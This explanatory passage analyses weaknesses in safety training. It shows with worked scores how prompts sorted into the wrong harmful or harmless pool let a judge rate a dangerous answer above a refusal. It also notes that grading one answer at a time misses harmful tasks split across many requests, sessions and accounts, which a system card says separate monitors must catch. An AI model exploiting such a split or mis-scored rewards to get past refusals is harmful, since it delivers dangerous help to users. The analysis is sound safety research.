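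SEAR's training depends on sorting harmful and harmless prompts correctly. If a harmless question is sorted with the harmful prompts, a helpful answer and a refusal both score about 1, since neither contains anything harmful. If a dangerous request is sorted with the harmless prompts, the refusal judge scores a dangerous answer above a refusal. Suppose Skywork correctly gives the dangerous answer 0.2 and the refusal 0.9, while the judge gives them 1 and 0. The averages are 0.6 and 0.45, so the dangerous answer scores higher. Kim and Kumar sorted the prompts by the data set they came from, so any mislabelled prompts in those data sets would cause these errors.

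Safe-completions score one answer at a time, so even perfect sorting and grading wouldn't cover users who spread a harmful task over many requests. Several partial answers could add up to something the policy would forbid in a single reply. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that users can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts, and it relies on separate monitoring systems to catch them.
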